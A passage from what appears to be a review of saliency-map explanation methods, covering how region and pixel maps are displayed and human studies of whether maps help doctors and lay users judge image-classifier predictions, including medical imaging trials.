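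"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" uses completeness to justify ranking regions by their scores. Completeness supports this less than it seems to, because it fixes the total for the whole image but not the effect of adding or removing one region, as the min example showed. The bright regions in an XRAI map are therefore not necessarily the ones the prediction depends on most.

Comparisons of region and pixel methods also need to control how much of the image each display highlights. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces another region-based method, does this in a user study of 150 photographs by giving all four displays the same highlighted area. This removes one advantage of broad maps, but participants were told to favour displays that highlighted relevant pixels, so the study still measures plausibility.

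### Choosing which maps to show

A careful display of one map still says little about a method if the researcher has picked the best example. AggAtt, from Rao and colleagues, shows results for a whole dataset. It uses their grids of four photographs, where the correct photograph is always in the same position. They sorted each method's 2,000 maps by the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. They then divided the ranking into six groups and averaged the maps in each:

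| Position in the ranking | Number of maps |
|---|---|
| Best 2% | 40 |
| 2–5% | 60 |
| 5–50% | 900 |
| 50–95% | 900 |
| 95–98% | 60 |
| Worst 2% | 40 |

The ranking has small groups at each end because most methods behaved consistently across the middle but differed sharply in their best and worst cases. Alongside the averages, Rao and colleagues show individual maps from the middle of the best and worst groups, which leaves them less room to choose flattering examples. When the network could see the whole grid, every method they displayed this way did badly on some images. Showing only a few selected successes would have hidden these failures.

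XRAI makes one map easier to read, while AggAtt shows how typical that map is. AggAtt's averages can look cleaner than the individual maps because averaging 900 images cancels random specks. The averages make sense only because the correct photograph stays in one place. In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different places, so averaging the maps would produce a blur. Researchers can instead sort the individual maps by a stated measure and show examples from fixed positions in the ranking, or show a random sample.

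## Studies of people who use saliency maps

A saliency map can be correct and clearly drawn without helping the person who looks at it. Researchers test whether maps help by giving people a task and measuring whether a map helps them make better decisions, notice more of the model's errors or predict its behaviour more accurately. People who see a map usually see the model's prediction too, and the prediction may help by itself. The most informative comparison is therefore between people who see only the prediction and people who also see the map.

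### Grading diabetic eye disease

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs on a five-point scale of severity. The doctors worked without help, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, or with the chart and an integrated gradients heatmap.

| Measure | No help | Grades | Grades and heatmap |
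|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease correctly detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Moderate or worse disease correctly ruled out | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the gain in detection came from the grades. With grades and heatmaps, the doctors' accuracy on the five-point scale rose for patients with the disease but fell for patients without it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people screened have moderate or worse disease. By these figures, doctors given the grades would detect about eight more cases and raise four or five more false alarms. Adding the heatmap would help them detect about one more case but lead to about five more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so the heatmap's true effect could be different. The extra false alarms may occur because a heatmap can have bright spots even on a healthy retina, especially if the software rescales each map to full brightness.

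The results for patients with the disease are more favourable to maps. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier summary covering nine of the doctors and 1,804 images. The doctors graded 47.5% of diseased cases exactly right without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with grades and heatmaps. The model alone graded 57.5% exactly right.

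For most images, heatmaps did not improve the grades. They helped when the patient had some disease and the model was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when the disease was advanced but its signs, such as scars from laser treatment, were easy to miss.

The doctors also became more confident with each level of help, according to Modern Retina (2019), and took longer over each image whether or not the patient had the disease. They didn't know they were being timed. Grading times fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the extra time.

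*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) reports better results with a different kind of network. The network adds up evidence from small patches of the retina, and up to 12 boxes show the doctor which patches contributed most. There is less doubt that these boxes are faithful, because they mark terms in the sum that produced the prediction. The study had six readers, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

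### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that maximises the classifier's confidence
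- a heatmap from an object detector that knew nothing about the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label

The researchers had also tried IG, the gradient and SHAP in a pilot, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

The classifier was right about only a third of the test images. It mislabelled another third, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool it.

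| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and object detector's heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

No heatmap made much difference to participants' accuracy on ImageNet. On dog breeds, which few people know well, participants were significantly less accurate when they saw either the extremal perturbation heatmaps or the similar photographs than when they saw only the confidence score.

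Heatmaps compare more favourably when the results are reweighted to match the usual mix of unaltered ImageNet photographs. The classifier alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence passed a cut-off, was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps up to 88.8%. But people shown the object detector's heatmaps also scored well above the classifier alone, so much of the benefit may have come from highlighting the main object rather than from information about how the classifier reached its prediction.

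Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six with similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but even with expert users, the maps didn't obviously help more than the photographs.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the names of the labels so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four possible labels and were asked for either the correct label or the one the model had predicted. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM, with 50 people in each study.

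| Result | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct label when the model was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct label when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Picked the model's prediction when it was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Picked the model's prediction when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

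Guessing would give 25% in the last four rows. When the model misidentified a bird, people chose the correct label no more often than by guessing, but they identified the model's own prediction about half the time. A faithful map should have this effect, because it shows the evidence behind the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Such a map may help someone predict the model's output without helping them judge whether it is right.

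Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their experiment can't show that the maps caused it, because nobody did the task without an explanation and people may tend to say yes anyway. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary greatly between people. This matters less for the four-way choice, which has a correct answer.

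Participants still valued the explanations highly. They wanted a model to be 6.2% more accurate before they would give up explanations in low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses, where a mistaken belief would do the most harm.

### When more trust looks like better judgement

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot errors. If a share p of the model's predictions is right, and people accept a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

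accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

A saliency map that makes people accept more of a model's predictions, whether right or wrong, can look helpful in one study and harmful in another. Suppose a map raises the acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both correct and incorrect predictions. If the model is right with probability p, people's accuracy changes by 0.1 × (2p − 1). It rises by eight points if the model is right 90% of the time, but falls by about three points if the model is right only a third of the time, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

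In that experiment, people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except those who saw the object detector's heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of text classification by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations improved results by making people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. Studies therefore need to report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions.

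Outside image classification, results are mixed. Studies found that attributions helped people predict book categories, judge the sentiment of film reviews and detect fake reviews, but were of little use for predicting house prices and sometimes made people worse at it. IG maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

### Automatic scores and human performance

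Researchers could skip expensive human studies if an automatic score predicted how well people would do with a map. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that compare a map with a box drawn around the object. The correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between such scores and how confident people were in a prediction.

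These results are evidence against box-based scores, but not directly against deletion or randomisation tests, because neither study compared those tests with human performance. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated their correlations using only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. A person who accepts every label is always right on such photographs, so the correlations don't show whether a better-placed map helps people catch errors.

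### Maps against experts' markings

Radiology studies usually compare saliency maps with areas that experts have marked. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung or pneumonia. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area scores above every pixel outside it.

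One control was a single average of the experts' markings on other patients' X-rays, which depends on neither the network nor the X-ray being explained.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (IG with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

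Only XRAI did significantly better than the average marking. SmoothGrad maps, with or without integrated gradients, located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

XRAI also failed the study's randomisation test on both sets of X-rays. After the researchers scrambled all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients resembled each other. XRAI therefore agreed best with the experts even though it was among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned. Its segments follow edges in the X-ray, which may explain both the agreement and the failed test.

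Guided Backpropagation passed this test, although it had failed in 2018. The pass mark was the average similarity between maps of different patients. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that largely copies the image would produce similar maps for different patients and could pass for that reason.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. One group of radiologists drew the reference markings, and a separate group supplied a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark's. Its brightest point landed inside the marked area 29.4% less often than the point chosen by a radiologist.

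Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular shapes. Its overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its coarse grid partly explains this. On an image 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 × 14 grid is about 143 pixels across, which is too large to outline a small lesion.

The experts marked where the disease is, but the network may have found its evidence elsewhere. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have used something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues warn that a hospital could reject a sound network because of a bad map.

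Good agreement is just as ambiguous, as the average marking shows. It is evidence that a map is plausible, but not that it is faithful unless we already know that the network uses the marked area. The same assumption appears in work on text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes papers that test attributions against people's labels for individual words in film reviews, and includes the 2017 IG paper among those that support a method with examples matching human understanding.

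If a doctor wants to know where an abnormality is, a saliency map should be judged by its agreement with experts, and a network trained to locate abnormalities does better on that test. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network. In the 2025 paper *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core.

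### Disuse and misuse

People may not benefit from a saliency map if they ignore it or trust it too much. Automation researchers call these problems disuse and misuse. Sundararajan and colleagues treat ignoring a cluttered map as disuse, and say that tuning a map until it agrees with the viewer leads to misuse. Such tuning can hide cases where the model's reasoning differs from a doctor's, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

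Tidying a map so that people don't ignore it can encourage them to misuse it, which can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Ignoring a map does no harm if it contains nothing useful.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review published in May 2026, describes results that fit both patterns. In a real emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This could be disuse, or the physicians may have already agreed with the model.

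The evidence of misuse is more direct. In one study, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI got them wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect advice. The heatmaps were drawn by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain this result. An eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

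### Do maps help clinicians?

The 2026 review covers 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging, 37 of which used attribution methods. At first sight its totals are encouraging. Among studies of all kinds of explanation that measured each outcome directly, these are the numbers reporting each result:

| Outcome | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
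| Diagnostic decisions | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding uncritical acceptance of wrong advice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row overstates the case for maps. One of its positive examples is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction helped, but the further gain from adding the map was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven of the 875 readings. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

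*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports one of the largest benefits. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, while reading time fell by about a quarter. But they saw each scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain could come from a second look. The study also had no condition in which the radiologists saw the AI's prediction without the map.

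Other controlled studies in the 2026 review found either no benefit or some harm. Coloured saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists who already had the AI's predictions. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding maps of the tumour's location to the AI's output lowered accuracy. However, a study of Grad-CAM in clinical use at three centres reported significantly better diagnoses.

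The evidence that maps help experts comes mainly from particular kinds of image, such as the difficult retinal photographs in the 2019 study, and from a few trials that found large gains but used weaker comparisons. An average over mostly routine cases could hide a benefit on difficult ones. Researchers could test this by showing maps only when the model's confidence is low or the image is poor, and by counting the errors that maps cause as well as those they prevent.

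Better-controlled studies support the claim that maps add confidence without accuracy, but that evidence is limited too. Two thirds of the studies in the review had ten or fewer clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for measured performance, because 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's outputs. No study in the review measured whether patients did better.
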